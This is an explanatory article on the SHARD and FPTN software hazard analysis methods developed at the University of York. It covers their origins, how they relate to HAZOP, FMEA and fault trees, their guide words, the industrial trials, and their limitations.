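# SHARD and FPTN: John McDermid's York methods for software hazard analysis and failure propagation

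## Why software needed its own hazard analysis

SHARD and FPTN are methods for studying how software can contribute to accidents in systems such as aircraft, cars and chemical plants. SHARD stands for Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design, and FPTN stands for Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation. Computer scientist John McDermid's group at the University of York developed both in the 1990s. Peter Fenelon led the work on FPTN, and David Pumfrey led the work on SHARD. McDermid supervised Pumfrey's doctorate and co-wrote the founding papers of both methods.

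FPTN came before SHARD. Fenelon and McDermid described a set of notations and prototype tools for assessing software in *Integrated techniques for software safety analysis* (1992), and published a second paper on the toolset in 1993. McDermid and Pumfrey proposed SHARD at a conference in 1994, but the name first appeared in a 1995 follow-up paper co-written with Fenelon and Mark Nicholson. Most of the development took place from 1994 to 1996, alongside case studies with British Aerospace companies. Pumfrey's *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999) set out the finished SHARD method and critically reviewed the alternatives, including FPTN.

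### Hazards and the older methods

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis* (McDermid, 2002) gives the example of a car losing its brakes. The same brake failure can end in a late arrival, a wrecked car or a death, depending on the speed, the road and the traffic. Because nobody can list in advance every accident a new car might have, engineers list hazards instead. Telling a hazard from an accident can be hard. When Pumfrey set an exercise about a level crossing, most participants first named "collision of train and road vehicle" as the hazard, but a collision is an accident. The hazard comes earlier, for instance when the gates are open to road traffic while a train is in the crossing.

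A car's speed sensor can illustrate how the established techniques work. A toothed wheel turns with the driven road wheels, a sensor produces a pulse as each tooth edge passes, and a control unit counts the pulses to calculate the speed. An automatic gearbox uses that speed to choose a gear. If the sensor stops producing pulses, the control unit calculates a speed of zero, and the gearbox may choose a gear so low that the wheels lock.

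Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) works forward to that result. The analyst lists the known ways each component fails and records the effects of each failure in a table. In the row for "no signal", the analyst traces the effects from the dead sensor to the locked wheels and notes that two protections, a cross-check against engine load and the mechanical interlocks on the gearbox, would also have to fail.

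A fault tree works backward from one unwanted event, here "no vehicle speed data supplied to gearbox controller". The analyst identifies its immediate causes, then the causes of those, until only basic failures remain: a broken wire, a dead sensor, a sensor mounted too far from the wheel, or failed signal electronics. AND and OR gates show how the causes combine. This design has no backup, so every gate is an OR and each basic failure is by itself a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the unwanted event. Engineers who know how often each part fails can calculate the probability of that event.

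The British chemical company ICI developed the third technique, the Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), in the mid-1960s to review designs for new plants. A team of about six people, including designers, operators and at least one independent expert, goes through the plant drawing pipe by pipe. They use guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to think of ways the flow could deviate from what the designers intended, then ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For the wire from the speed sensor, "no" could mean missing pulses and "more" could mean extra pulses from electrical noise, which make the car seem faster than it is. The team can begin without a list of component failures.

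### What is different about software

Software can do harm only through the system it controls. Leveson (1986) wrote in *Building Safe Software* that computers "are not inherently unsafe". McDermid explains that damage comes from an uncontrolled release of energy or the escape of something harmful, and software has neither to release. A wrong number in a speed calculation hurts nobody until a gearbox acts on it. An analyst therefore has to start from the hazards of the whole machine and trace them back to the software.

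For a long time, many engineers did not extend hazard analysis into the computer. Pumfrey writes that, until shortly before the York work, the prevailing view was that a system would be safe if systems engineers specified what the computer had to do and programmers implemented the specification correctly. According to *Software safety hazard analysis*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, software was "frequently overlooked during system hazard analyses".

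Software also does not wear out. A hardware fault can disturb a program as it runs, but the program's own flaws have been there since somebody wrote the specification or the code. Redmill, Chudleigh and Catmur (1997), in *Use of Hazard Analysis Techniques During the Product Life Cycle*, observed that design mistakes may often outweigh random hardware faults in programmable electronic systems. The older techniques therefore lack much of the information they depend on. FMEA starts from known failure modes, but software has no standard catalogue of them. Quantifying a fault tree requires failure rates, and a design error has no obvious rate.

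A program can meet its specification and still be dangerous. Pumfrey therefore measures failure against intent, meaning what safety really requires, whereas many American researchers measured it against the specification. A story from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fault tree handbook illustrates the disagreement. During an early battle of the American Civil War, General Beauregard sent an officer three messengers in turn, the second and third with amended orders. They arrived out of sequence, and the officer did the wrong thing. The handbook holds that nothing in this system failed, since each rider did his job, and Leveson agrees. Pumfrey replies that the general failed, because he did not foresee that the sequence mattered or that a rider might be late. Under either definition, checking each rider against his own instructions would not have caught the problem, and software has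 many components that can cause the same kind of problem.

Pumfrey calls mistakes in requirements "by far the most significant cause" of software failing to do what was intended, and McDermid likewise traces many safety problems to requirements rather than coding, but neither gives figures for how common such mistakes are. Pumfrey does cite figures for deaths, from a survey that MacKenzie published in 1994. MacKenzie put computer-related deaths worldwide up to the end of 1992 at 1,100, give or take 1,000, and attributed about 3% of them to software failures, 4% to physical failures of computer equipment and 92% to the interaction between people and computers. MacKenzie warned that the data were too poor for sound statistics. Even so, they are a reason not to expect too much from any method that looks only at the software.

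### Known and unknown causes and effects

In 1992 Fenelon proposed sorting safety techniques by what the analyst knows at the start. The cause and effect of a problem may each be known or unknown, which gives a grid of four cells.

| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Effect known | Documentary: notations that record established behaviour | Deductive: fault trees |
| Effect unknown | Inductive: FMEA | Exploratory: HAZOP |

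A new software design belongs in the exploratory cell. Its components do not exist yet, so nobody has seen them fail or worked out which wrong outputs would matter to the machine around them. A fault tree starts from a known unwanted event and an FMEA from known failure modes, so neither analysis can begin. HAZOP can, because it starts from a drawing and a set of prompts.

Fenelon designed FPTN to be a single method that could serve in all four cells. Pumfrey wanted much the same thing but found no existing technique that could do it, so he adapted HAZOP, the closest fit for the early stages of design.

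Pumfrey also thought the grid too coarse. It put functional failure analysis (FFA), in which engineers consider what happens if each function is missing, unwanted or wrong, in the same inductive cell as FMEA. Yet engineers use FFA early, on hypothetical failures, to decide what the design must guard against, whereas a safety FMEA (at least in European practice) checks a completed design against known failures of its components. Pumfrey added a third state, "projected", between unknown and known. The distinction matters because software companies had come to use FFA as proof of safety. They called a design acceptable because it coped with every failure they had imagined, but this did not show that the real failures would match the imagined ones.

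### An output as a service

FFA, already the most widely used early analysis for software, had another weakness in its vague third prompt, "function provided incorrectly". Analysts usually took this to mean that the function delivers a wrong value, so they overlooked timing errors.

Research on fault-tolerant computing provided a more exact vocabulary. It treats each output of a computer as a service, meaning a particular value delivered within a particular interval of time. For the gearbox, a correct service is the right speed, delivered in time to choose the gear. Either the value or the timing can be wrong while the other is right.

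Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava, at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, built a hierarchy of failures on this idea in 1989:

- Omission: no service arrives.
- Value failure: a wrong value arrives within the correct interval.
- Timing failure: the correct value arrives outside the interval.
- Emission: an expected response arrives with the wrong value, the wrong timing or both.
- Byzantine failure: the component may do anything at all.

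The broader classes contain the narrower ones. For example, an omission counts as a timing failure with an infinite delay, or as a value failure with a null value.

In 1990, Bondavalli and Simoncini classified the value and timing of a service separately. Its timing can be correct, early, late or infinitely late. Its value can be correct, missing, or wrong in a "coarse" or "subtle" way. The recipient can detect a coarse error but not a subtle one. The York group built SHARD on this scheme because of that distinction, since a design can respond only to failures that something in it detects.

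If the speed calculated from a car's sensor drops instantly from motorway pace to zero, the control unit can reject the reading because the car cannot slow down that fast. But a speed that is consistently a little low looks like ordinary driving. Whether an error counts as subtle depends on what other information the recipient has. Zero is a normal speed for a parked car, but it is suspicious if the engine is turning fast under heavy load. Pumfrey noted a gap in the scheme, which considers detectability only for values and not for timing.

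The York group added a class called commission, in which the system produces an output when a correct system would have produced none. For example, a car might apply its brakes with no command from the driver. Both earlier schemes classify failures of an expected service, and they have no natural place for an unrequested one except the catch-all Byzantine class. SHARD's guide words grew out of the enlarged list, and Fenelon drew on the same two earlier schemes for the failure types in FPTN.

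### Leveson's software fault trees

Leveson made the most developed earlier attempt to apply a classical technique to software. In two 1983 papers, she and Harvey applied fault trees to program code. The analyst takes an output that would contribute to a hazard, finds the statement that produces it, and works backward through the program, asking at each step what must have been true for execution to reach that point. If an AND gate requires contradictory conditions, the analyst prunes that branch. If every branch is pruned, the code cannot produce the dangerous output; otherwise, the remaining branches describe the inputs that would produce it. Used on an assembly-language program of about 1,250 lines, the method revealed failure modes that nobody had considered. A later version provided tree templates for each kind of statement in Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work.

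Pumfrey accepted that the method could be made to work but found it extremely cumbersome. The tree fragment he prints as an example covers just 12 lines of code. Loops are worse, because the analyst must draw an entire subtree for each pass, and there is no easy way to simplify when two or more variables in the loop depend on each other. The published templates also contained errors. His more basic objection was that, because code does not degrade, a software fault tree can reveal only what other ways of examining the program text could, in principle, also find.

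The method did have some successes. Engineers applied it to a nuclear protection system at the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro, and unpublished trials at York suggested that it helped in reviewing old code by directing the reader's attention to the hazards. Leveson herself thought it practical only where a small part of a program is safety-critical. McDermid similarly concluded in 2002 that the trees had worked well in particular circumstances but were hard to apply to large programs without mechanical support, and that opinion was moving towards automated code analysis and proof.

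### Designs thrown over the wall

Even with better notation, analysts cannot build a fault tree of the code until the code has been written, and by then a mistake in the requirements is expensive to fix. The York group complained that designers threw their designs "over the wall" to safety assessors, who worked separately and reported back late. Fenelon and McDermid considered the main shortcoming of existing techniques to be their poor integration with each other and with the rest of the development process.

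Pumfrey describes a safety analyst who gave a design team a complex 20-page fault tree without commentary and concluded that it contained "no derived requirements". The analysis was valid only if the design met the tree's many assumptions about backup components, fault detection and failure rates, but the analyst thought this too obvious to mention. The designers took the conclusion to mean that they could change whatever they liked.

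Companies reported similar problems in an informal survey that Pumfrey carried out at the start of his research. They built safety-critical software, mainly for avionics and railway signalling. Many of their projects identified the hazards of the whole system thoroughly but could not turn them into requirements for the software early enough to influence it. Once there was a first software design, the teams struggled to decide how critical each function was.

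## SHARD: finding dangerous deviations in a software design

SHARD applies the HAZOP approach to the information flows in a software design, such as a speed reading passing from a sensor to a program or from one software function to another. Designers can use it before anyone has written the code.

Pumfrey wanted the design team to be responsible for the analysis and to use its results as requirements for the next stage of design. At best, a SHARD study gives engineers confidence that the system can be safe if the programmers build it as designed and follow the recommendations, but it is not evidence that the finished system is safe.

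### Working backward from the outputs

The designer first explains the drawing to the analysts, including what should happen at start-up, at shutdown, during maintenance and after a power cut. The analysts also review the hazards that engineers have already found in the whole machine. They then choose a flow and write down what it carries, how often it occurs, how much delay is acceptable and how the data travel. Before looking for failures, they check that the flow would be safe if it worked as intended.

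The analysts start with the computer system's outputs, move to the flows that feed them, and finish with the inputs. Pumfrey chose this order after analysing several versions of one design in different ways, and gives two reasons why it saves effort.

If no failure of an output is dangerous, anything that feeds only that output cannot be dangerous either, and the analysts can deal with it in a line or two. Analysts who start from the inputs do not yet know which failures matter, so they have to follow every deviation through the whole system, including many that turn out to be harmless.

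People also find it easier to suggest what might cause a deviation than to work out its effects. Outputs are the exception, because a wrong output has an obvious result, such as an actuator moving to the wrong position or part of a display being missing. Once the analysts have recorded those results, they can describe an internal failure by naming the output failure it contributes to. In the trials, analysts working in other orders sometimes went straight from an internal failure to its final result without recording the steps in between.

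One line on a drawing may carry several pieces of information. For example, a lift controller might send its motor a speed, a direction and a start or stop command in a single record. Errors in each would have different effects, so analysts study each item separately. In a telephone exchange, nobody can know what each packet of sound contains, so Pumfrey advises analysts to assume that any call the exchange might damage is a call to the emergency services.

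### Five guide words

For each flow, the analysts consider five guide words, which grew out of the failure classes used in research on fault-tolerant computing:

- **Omission:** the information never arrives.
- **Commission:** information arrives when none should.
- **Early:** the information arrives too soon.
- **Late:** the information arrives too late.
- **Value:** the information is wrong.

Each guide word can suggest several deviations. An omission might be one missed message, every third message missing, or a stream that stops for good. A controller might cope with one missed reading but not with a permanent loss of readings, so the analysts consider each case. A commission might be an expected message sent twice or one that nobody intended.

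"Early" and "late" can refer to a deadline or to the order of events. Many control computers repeat their work in a fixed cycle, and analysts use the cycle to distinguish early and late messages from omissions and commissions. A delayed message that still arrives within its cycle is late. If it arrives in the next cycle, the analysts record an omission in the cycle that needed it and a commission in the cycle where it arrived.

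Some deviations fit more than one guide word. A record that arrives with a field missing could count as an omission or as a wrong value. Pumfrey accepts either choice, as long as the analysts treat similar cases the same way.

Accounts of SHARD differ on the number of guide words. Lisagor (2010), in *Failure Logic Modelling*, lists six, with "too high value" and "too low value" in place of "value". Pumfrey's early versions also had six, but divided value errors into those the recipient could detect and those it could not. His finished method has the five above. Separating high from low makes sense for a speed or a temperature but not for a yes-or-no signal, so the single word "value" applies more widely.

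### Tracing causes and effects

A deviation that the analysts can imagine may not be possible, so they next look for plausible causes. Pumfrey adapted three headings from fault tree analysis to prompt them:

- **Primary:** the flow itself fails, for example because of a broken data link or a coding fault in the function that sends the data.
- **Secondary:** something else disrupts the sender, such as a failed processor or a bad input.
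- **Command:** the flow could work correctly, but something tells it to do the wrong thing. For example, the operating system might run the sending function too late.

If the analysts find no plausible cause, they record that as their reason for accepting the deviation. Pumfrey still advises looking briefly at the effects, in case somebody thinks of a cause later.

When tracing effects, the analysts describe only what happens to the function or data store that receives the information. Effects further along belong to another flow, which they have usually analysed already because they work backward. Pumfrey illustrates this with three functions. Function A sends raw data to function B, which filters the data and puts the result in a store. Function C reads the store and calculates an output.

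The table below shows one SHARD row, laid out vertically, for the case where A sends nothing. The chain of failures is Pumfrey's, and the other entries are examples of what an analyst might write.

| SHARD column | Entry for the flow of raw data from A to B |
|---|---|
| Guide word | Omission |
| Deviation | A stops sending raw data |
| Possible causes | Primary: a coding fault traps A in an endless loop. Secondary: the processor running A fails. Command: the operating system never runs A. |
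| Effects | B cannot refresh the store. Cross-reference to "value" on C's output: C reads old data and produces a wrong result. |
| Detection and protection | C could detect old data if each stored item carried the time of its creation, but the design has no such check. |
| Justification or recommendation | Change the design: add a time to each stored item, and specify what C must do when the data are too old. |

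Even if C calculates correctly, its output reflects conditions before A stopped. The failure has spread from A to B as an omission and then become a wrong value at C. Pumfrey calls the spread "propagation" and the change of failure type "transformation". The York group's other method, FPTN, provides a notation for recording such chains.

The recommended change would not eliminate the failure. If C detects that its data are old, it can raise a warning or estimate a new value from earlier ones, but it still lacks a correct, current reading. Pumfrey thinks that, in general, the only components that can stop a deviation completely are voters, which compare several copies of an input and can ignore a faulty one.

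To complete the row, the analysts ask whether anything could detect the deviation, and then whether the design does so. They may accept the design, ask for more information or recommend a change. The best change removes the hazard. If that isn't possible, the designers should make the hazard less likely or limit its effects, and rely on warnings only as a last resort. Pumfrey cautions that extra protection also adds complexity. The study ends with a report that summarises the findings and main recommendations.

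### How the trials changed the method

The York group originally proposed a more complicated method, in which each project would build its own table of specialised guide words, with a row for each combination of data type and communication protocol in its design notation. Pumfrey gives an example for MASCOT, a family of notations that describe software as a network of processes exchanging data. In MASCOT, a protocol called a pool holds the latest value and never makes the receiving process wait, so the table replaced "late" with "old data". Another protocol, the channel, makes the receiving process wait for new data, so the table kept "late". For a yes-or-no reading from a device, the table described a wrong value as "stuck at 0" or "stuck at 1".

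Pumfrey first tried this version with British Aerospace Systems and Equipment in Plymouth, which was connecting an existing gun control system to the command system of a new class of frigate. He and two engineers analysed a few flows and recorded some 70 entries on about 15 pages. The gun control system had been in service for more than ten years, and its designers had left little record of their safety reasoning, so most of the entries were questions for the engineers trying to work out how it operated. The small, informal group made good progress, but the company could not spare enough staff time to complete the study.

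The next trial was on an avionics system that handled tests, configuration and maintenance data for an aircraft. Pumfrey led a team of five, which followed the working procedures in a draft of the UK Ministry of Defence (MODUK) Defence Standard 00-58, *Hazop Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics Part 1* (1996). After two days, including a half-day practice exercise, the team had agreed on the analysis of only seven flows, three of which were nearly the same. Even so, they confirmed a suspected hazard that the system's earlier hazard analysis did not include.

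The team struggled partly because some members could not easily read the design notation and many questions needed an expert who was not in the room. The team also found the table of guide words more of a hindrance than a help. They spent a long time agreeing on the words, kept finding cases that did not fit, and had to go back over completed pages. The distinction between detectable and undetectable errors also confused them, because "detectable" could mean either that somebody could design a check or that the system already had one. They said they would have preferred to work with the six basic failure classes, and that HAZOP's traditional words would have been less relevant.

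Pumfrey dropped the table and used the six classes directly as guide words. He also stopped requiring a full team for every part of the analysis. A team could still review the overall design, but designers could analyse the details themselves and submit their results for peer review, or a safety analyst could join the existing reviewers. *Experience with the application of HAZOP to computer-based systems* (McDermid, Nicholson and colleagues, 1995) reported concerns about the traditional team approach and described SHARD as an alternative. The name SHARD may be slightly older, since another York paper, usually dated 1994, also uses it.

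A third study examined a computer-assisted braking system. Pumfrey and another researcher spent about 300 hours over two months analysing and redesigning it, and recorded 73 deviations on 9 main flows. That is roughly four hours per deviation, including the redesign and repeating much of the analysis at least twice as the design changed. At one point they analysed the old design as if it already contained their proposed corrections. The resulting analysis did not match any version of the drawings and sometimes contradicted itself. SHARD analysts must now study one fixed version exactly as drawn, including its obvious mistakes.

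The braking study also led to the backward order and the five guide words. The researchers realised that failures of any kind, including missing or late messages, may or may not be detectable by the recipient. They therefore gave detectability its own column in the table and merged the two value classes into one.

They also had to abandon the assumption that they could study application software separately from the hardware and operating system. The brakes used three processors that exchanged messages and voted on critical information, so a scheduling or hardware fault could cause a dangerous deviation in the software. The researchers listed these faults as causes but left their investigation to other methods. When one researcher tried working alone, he or she made much less progress per hour than the two made together.

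Engineers at British Aerospace Dynamics carried out most of the fourth study. They examined a system that prevented two missile launchers at opposite ends of a frigate from firing at the same time, since the missiles' paths might cross overhead. Pumfrey guided a one-day meeting at the start. Although he knew nothing about the system beforehand, the group quickly identified the backup data link between the launchers, and the way the software switched to it, as concerns. The company had already identified the same areas in its own analyses.

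The engineers later became unsure whether they had to protect against every deviation a guide word suggested. Pumfrey clarified that they had to protect only against deviations with plausible causes. The study ended with an internal memo that recommended SHARD for the company's safety process.

### Weighing the evidence

Chris Harper, formerly of British Aerospace Airbus, presented the results of a separate trial at a workshop in York in April 1996. He had applied SHARD to a partly completed design and found a problem that the project's developers had discovered only when they tested the equipment on a rig. The analysis cost less than 1/25 as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warns that this one problem distorts the comparison. The study was also retrospective, and Pumfrey does not say whether Harper already knew about the problem.

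Harper's more cautious conclusion was that SHARD cost about as much as other methods, such as functional failure analysis (FFA). The avionics team thought SHARD would cost substantially more than FFA, even after they solved the problems with their meetings, but they expected it to be easier for beginners and saw benefits in using a team early in a project. The estimates may differ because the avionics one came from a team of five people who worked together in meetings.

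For the few flows it covered in the avionics trial, SHARD identified every safety-related failure in the corresponding FFA and showed more clearly how the failures were connected. But some members of the team had also worked on the FFA, so they already knew what it contained.

None of the trials was a controlled comparison. Pumfrey led or took part in the first three, and even in the missile study he ran the opening meeting and helped at a second one when the engineers ran into difficulty. The Airbus trial was the most independent, but it covered only one design. By 1999, at least two companies had provisionally recommended SHARD for their safety processes, but nobody had fully applied it to a live project. The gun control project was live, but its SHARD study was never finished.

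Pumfrey explains why a fair test would be difficult. Accidents are too rare for accident rates to reveal much, and developing a whole safety-critical system twice would be far too expensive. Researchers could instead plant errors in a design and see which method finds more. But if different people used each method, differences in skill might explain the result, while people who used both would carry ideas from the first analysis into the second. Small artificial examples avoid the expense but may not contain the subtle problems found in real projects.

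These are good reasons not to expect a conclusive experiment, but a useful one was still possible. Pumfrey acknowledges that SHARD, unlike most new methods, has a close equivalent to compare against, the HAZOP described in Defence Standard 00-58. Several teams could have used each method on the same flawed design, which would have reduced the influence of any one analyst's skill.

Without such tests, nobody knows what proportion of hazards SHARD misses. In 2002, McDermid called functional failure analysis and similar work "judgemental and error prone", and cited an estimate that typical analyses find only 80% of hazards or their high-level causes. He gave no source for the estimate, and it was not a measurement of SHARD. But SHARD also depends on people thinking of the right deviation, and McDermid accepted that any set of guide words is hard to validate.

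McDermid also pointed out that new hazards can enter at each stage as designers add detail, so analysts should in principle repeat their work at every stage. In his experience, they tended to do it once, at a level close to the code, because repeating it would be very onerous. Pumfrey intended SHARD to begin much earlier.

### Paths that are not on the drawing

Another weakness of SHARD is that it relies on the design drawing, which shows the flows the designers intended, while information can also travel in ways nobody intended. For example, a faulty function might overwrite memory that belongs to another function. Because the drawing has no flow between the two, the SHARD table has no page for one. The analysts might still identify the overwriting as a cause when they study the damaged function's output, but only if they look beyond the drawing.

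Defence Standard 00-58 dealt with this partly by widening the study. Lisagor explains that the standard applies guide words to components and to the structure of the system as well as to flows, to reduce HAZOP's dependence on the intended layout. The Ministry of Defence kept HAZOP's original words and added "early" and "late" for timing and "before" and "after" for order. This gave analysts more guide words than SHARD's five, and more aspects of the design to apply them to.

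Pumfrey addressed some unintended paths with a separate method, Low-level Interaction Safety Analysis (LISA). British Aerospace needed evidence that less critical software in a cockpit display could not interfere with more critical software on the same processors. Analysts using LISA go through the computer's memory, registers and timing events, and argue that no failure of these would lead to an unsafe state. Unlike SHARD, LISA requires a detailed design, so it cannot guide early design choices.

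The standard and SHARD were developed at the same time. The Ministry had named HAZOP as a method it could require on defence projects, but there was little guidance on using it for computers. It set up an industry group to write some, and Pumfrey sent comments on the drafts based on the SHARD trials. This made the two methods more alike, but important differences remained. The standard recommended working forward from the inputs and expected a full team, whereas SHARD works backward and allows one or two people to do much of the analysis.

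MODUK published the standard in July 1996 for engineers who chose to use HAZOP in their hazard analysis. Because the standard was guidance, Pumfrey understood that defence suppliers could use SHARD instead if they justified the choice. In 2000, MODUK issued a new edition of the application guidance, *HAZOP Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics*, but superseded it in December 2004.

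## FPTN: recording how failures spread and change

A SHARD study examines one flow at a time, so it records a failure that crosses several functions in several cross-referenced tables. FPTN shows the whole chain in one diagram. Boxes represent components, arrows between them represent failures, and short logical equations inside each box show which incoming failures cause which outgoing ones.

Fenelon and McDermid developed FPTN while working on the Software Safety Assessment Procedures project at York. *Model-based Dependability Analysis*, a review of the field by Sharvia, Kabir and colleagues, places it among the pioneering attempts to base safety analysis on a model of the system.

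### Inside a module

In FPTN, each box represents a module. The analyst writes the module's name and criticality at the top, along with a flag if it has an exception handler (software that takes over when something goes wrong). Incoming failures go on the left and outgoing failures on the right. Each has a name and a letter for its type, such as "t" for timing, "v" for value, "o" for omission or "c" for commission. The standard types match SHARD's guide words, according to Lisagor, but analysts can refine them or add their own.

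Pumfrey prints a sample module with four incoming failures: A and B are timing failures, and C and X are wrong values. It has these entries:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D:o = A:t AND B:t | Omission D occurs if timing failures A and B both occur. |
| E:c = B:t OR C:v | Commission E occurs if either B or C occurs. |
| X:v handled by [mechanism] | A protection mechanism inside the component stops X. |
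| F:o generated by processor failure | Omission F starts inside the component. |

Each outgoing failure has at most one equation. Analysts use "handled by" only for a mechanism that always stops the failure, such as a circuit breaker that trips when the current is too high.

A component can pass on a failure while working exactly as specified. Lisagor gives the example of a hydraulic valve that closes on a mistaken command, so the pipe beyond it loses pressure. An FPTN diagram shows this as a commission entering the valve's module and an omission leaving it.

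Analysts draw an arrow between two FPTN modules only if they know of a failure that passes between them, as Wolforth explains in *Specification and use of component failure patterns* (2010). Two programs that constantly exchange data may therefore have no arrow between them. A program that can overwrite another's memory should have an arrow to it, even if the design shows no connection. Physical failures can also spread outside the intended paths. Lisagor notes that short circuits and hydraulic leaks may not travel in the same direction as the flows on the design drawing.

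FPTN can therefore record unintended paths that a SHARD table cannot, but it does not help analysts find them. If no arrow connects two modules, the reader cannot tell whether the analysts ruled out a failure there or never considered one.

A module can contain smaller modules, in which case its box has a shadow. Nesting modules lets analysts show a braking system, for example, as a single module in the overall diagram and its sensors, processors and valves in a more detailed one.

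### How a late answer becomes a wrong one

A watchdog timer shows how a failure can change type. The timer monitors a task and steps in if it takes too long. Suppose the task calculates a position by making a rough estimate and then improving it. If the task overruns, the timer forces it to hand over the best estimate it has so far. The next component gets an answer on time, but the answer is only approximate. The timing failure has become a value failure:

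approximate answer:v = task overrun:t

This may be worthwhile, since many control systems tolerate a small error better than a delay. But the designers of the next component must now plan for inaccurate positions instead of late ones, and inaccurate ones may be harder to detect. An analyst who recorded the overrun simply as "handled" would hide this problem from them.

The timer can also fail. If it is a separate module, its failure becomes another input to the task's module, and the answer is late only if both things go wrong:

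late answer:t = task overrun:t AND timer failure:o

The equation ignores the order of events, but if the timer fails just after it has forced an answer, the answer still arrives on time. In 2011, a group including Lisagor and McDermid published Temporal-FPTN, an extension that can take order into account. Sharvia and colleagues explain that it produces sequences of failures, whereas the original notation supports only static analysis.

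### One module, several fault trees

The equations contain the same information as small fault trees. For example, if a failure occurs when "(A AND B) OR C" is true, either C alone or A and B together will cause it. Each group of failures joined by AND is enough by itself. The analyst can delete any group that contains more than it needs, such as "A AND C" when C alone is enough. The groups that remain after all such deletions are the minimal cut sets of a fault tree with the outgoing failure at the top.

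Because a module has a separate equation for each outgoing failure, Fenelon said it contained a "forest" of fault trees. Pumfrey thought a cause-consequence chart, which can show several effects of one event, was a better comparison. In his sample module, timing failure B contributes to both D and E, a link that is easy to miss when D and E have separate trees.

Analysts can follow the arrows forward to fill in an FMEA table or backward to build a fault tree. Wolforth sees this link between the two kinds of analysis as FPTN's main benefit.

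### A pump and its power supply

Lisagor illustrates the notation with a hydraulic pump that has an electric motor and should deliver constant pressure. The pump can break completely or "struggle", meaning it responds weakly to the power it receives, perhaps because of a fault in the motor's windings.

| Failure at the output | Incoming causes | Internal causes |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | No fluid, or no power | Pump broken |
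| Late pressure | Late power | Pump struggling during start-up |
| Wrong pressure | Current too high or too low | Pump struggling (low pressure only) |

The first row gives an equation with three minimal cut sets, each containing one failure:

no pressure = no fluid OR no power OR pump broken

With probabilities for each cause, an engineer can estimate how often the pump will deliver no pressure. The figures below are invented for illustration and cover one hour of operation:

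- No fluid: 2 in 100,000
- No power: 1 in 10,000
- Pump broken: 1 in 100,000

If the causes are independent, the total is about 1.3 in 10,000. Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the risk because it counts an hour with two failures twice, but the difference is negligible when the probabilities are this small.

Now suppose the designers add an identical second pump with its own fluid but the same power supply, and either pump can provide all the pressure the system needs. The system loses pressure only if both pumps stop:

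(no fluid 1 OR no power OR pump 1 broken) AND (no fluid 2 OR no power OR pump 2 broken)

Multiplying this out gives nine combinations. Five of them include "no power", which stops both pumps by itself, so they reduce to that single failure. The other four each require one fault in the first pump or its fluid and another in the second pump or its fluid. Apart from power failures, each pump has a 3 in 100,000 chance of stopping, so the chance that both stop in this way is about 9 in 10 billion. The total chance of losing both pumps is therefore still about 1 in 10,000, almost all of it from power failure.

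The second pump has reduced the risk by less than a quarter. A third pump on the same supply would make almost no difference, but giving the second pump its own, equally reliable supply would reduce the risk to about 1.7 in 100 million. An engineer who overlooked the shared supply in the original two-pump design and treated the pumps as independent would calculate that same figure, underestimating the risk by a factor of nearly 6,000.

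An FPTN diagram makes the mistake easier to spot, because it shows "no power" leaving the power supply's module and entering both pumps. Analysts still have to combine the equations themselves. Wolforth describes FPTN as strictly descriptive, and Sharvia and colleagues say that doing each analysis by hand made FPTN harder to use on a changing design. Later methods automated this work.

### Specifications and software zones

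Fenelon intended FPTN to support safety work from the first concept to the finished product. According to Pumfrey, analysts would begin by dividing the system into modules and connecting them with failures they thought might exist, some of which a SHARD study could supply. Starting with the smallest modules, they would then use a modified form of software fault tree analysis to check whether the code could produce each suspected failure, and correct the FPTN diagram accordingly. This plan relied on fault trees of program code, which Pumfrey considered too cumbersome for most purposes.

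A simpler use was to summarise existing analyses. If a project already had fault trees and FMEA tables for its components, analysts could condense them into FPTN modules and see how failures in one analysis led to failures in another.

The York group also proposed using modules as specifications. Before anyone designs a component, engineers would state which failures it may pass on and under what conditions. A design satisfies the specification if its failures are "no worse" than those allowed. For example, a specification might permit a late answer only if a task overruns and its watchdog timer also fails. A design without a timer would be worse, because an overrun alone would make the answer late. A design that gave a late answer only if a third thing also went wrong would be acceptable.

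The rule is harder to apply when the failures are of different types. A missing speed reading may be safer than a wrong one if the gearbox can hold its current gear, but not if it treats a missing reading as zero. Lisagor raises a broader difficulty with agreeing on such interfaces in advance. Safety engineers discover how components can harm each other by analysing them, so a full list of the failures that will pass between separately designed systems would depend on analysis they have not yet done.

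Another proposal was to use FPTN to find "zones" in software. Aircraft engineers study physical zones because a fire or a burst pipe can damage nearby equipment that has no designed connection to it. Distance means little in software, so a zone would consist of the modules that a failure can reach. Analysts could follow the arrows from a faulty processor, for example, to check whether its failure could affect both a main function and its backup.

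### A notation without a method

Pumfrey called FPTN "extremely powerful and flexible" but complained that the published papers suggested several uses without giving a detailed method for any of them. Most case studies that used the notation did so only to summarise results obtained by more traditional means. By 1999, he considered it suitable only for such summaries.

Lisagor reached a similar view more than ten years later, writing that the research "has not been finalised" and that parts of the notation were still undefined. Every module has a criticality, but Fenelon never fully described what it meant or how to derive it from the rest of the model. Lisagor guessed that it was meant to resemble the safety levels in software standards. Fenelon also mentioned an "infrastructure" type of failure without fully explaining it.

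FPTN's lack of a method was probably a serious handicap. Lisagor points out that FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP, the techniques that spread beyond their original industries, all came with substantial guidance on how to do the analysis. Several techniques whose descriptions concentrated on the diagrams, including cause-consequence charts, did not spread in the same way. Pumfrey found HAZOP the easiest technique to teach because it combines a well-defined procedure with fairly simple ideas.

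He also doubted that engineers wanted a notation as detailed as FPTN. Early designs change quickly, so a careful analysis may soon be out of date. The engineers in his own case studies usually knew about the most serious problems before the formal analysis began, and resented spending a lot of time confirming them. Participants in one study jokingly measured complexity in units of "one headful", the amount one person could understand. FPTN models are also laborious to update. Wolforth notes that a change to a component may alter both the failures it passes on and where they go, so analysts have to rebuild its module.

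Pumfrey had designed SHARD partly to avoid these problems, so he was not a neutral judge, but he acknowledged the case for FPTN. A project that used one notation throughout would need less training and only one tool, and its engineers could more easily compare alternative designs or check a finished system against its requirements. Lisagor adds that building a failure model can be valuable even if nobody analyses the model afterwards. Building it makes engineers look at the system differently from its designers, and they may notice dependencies the designers missed.

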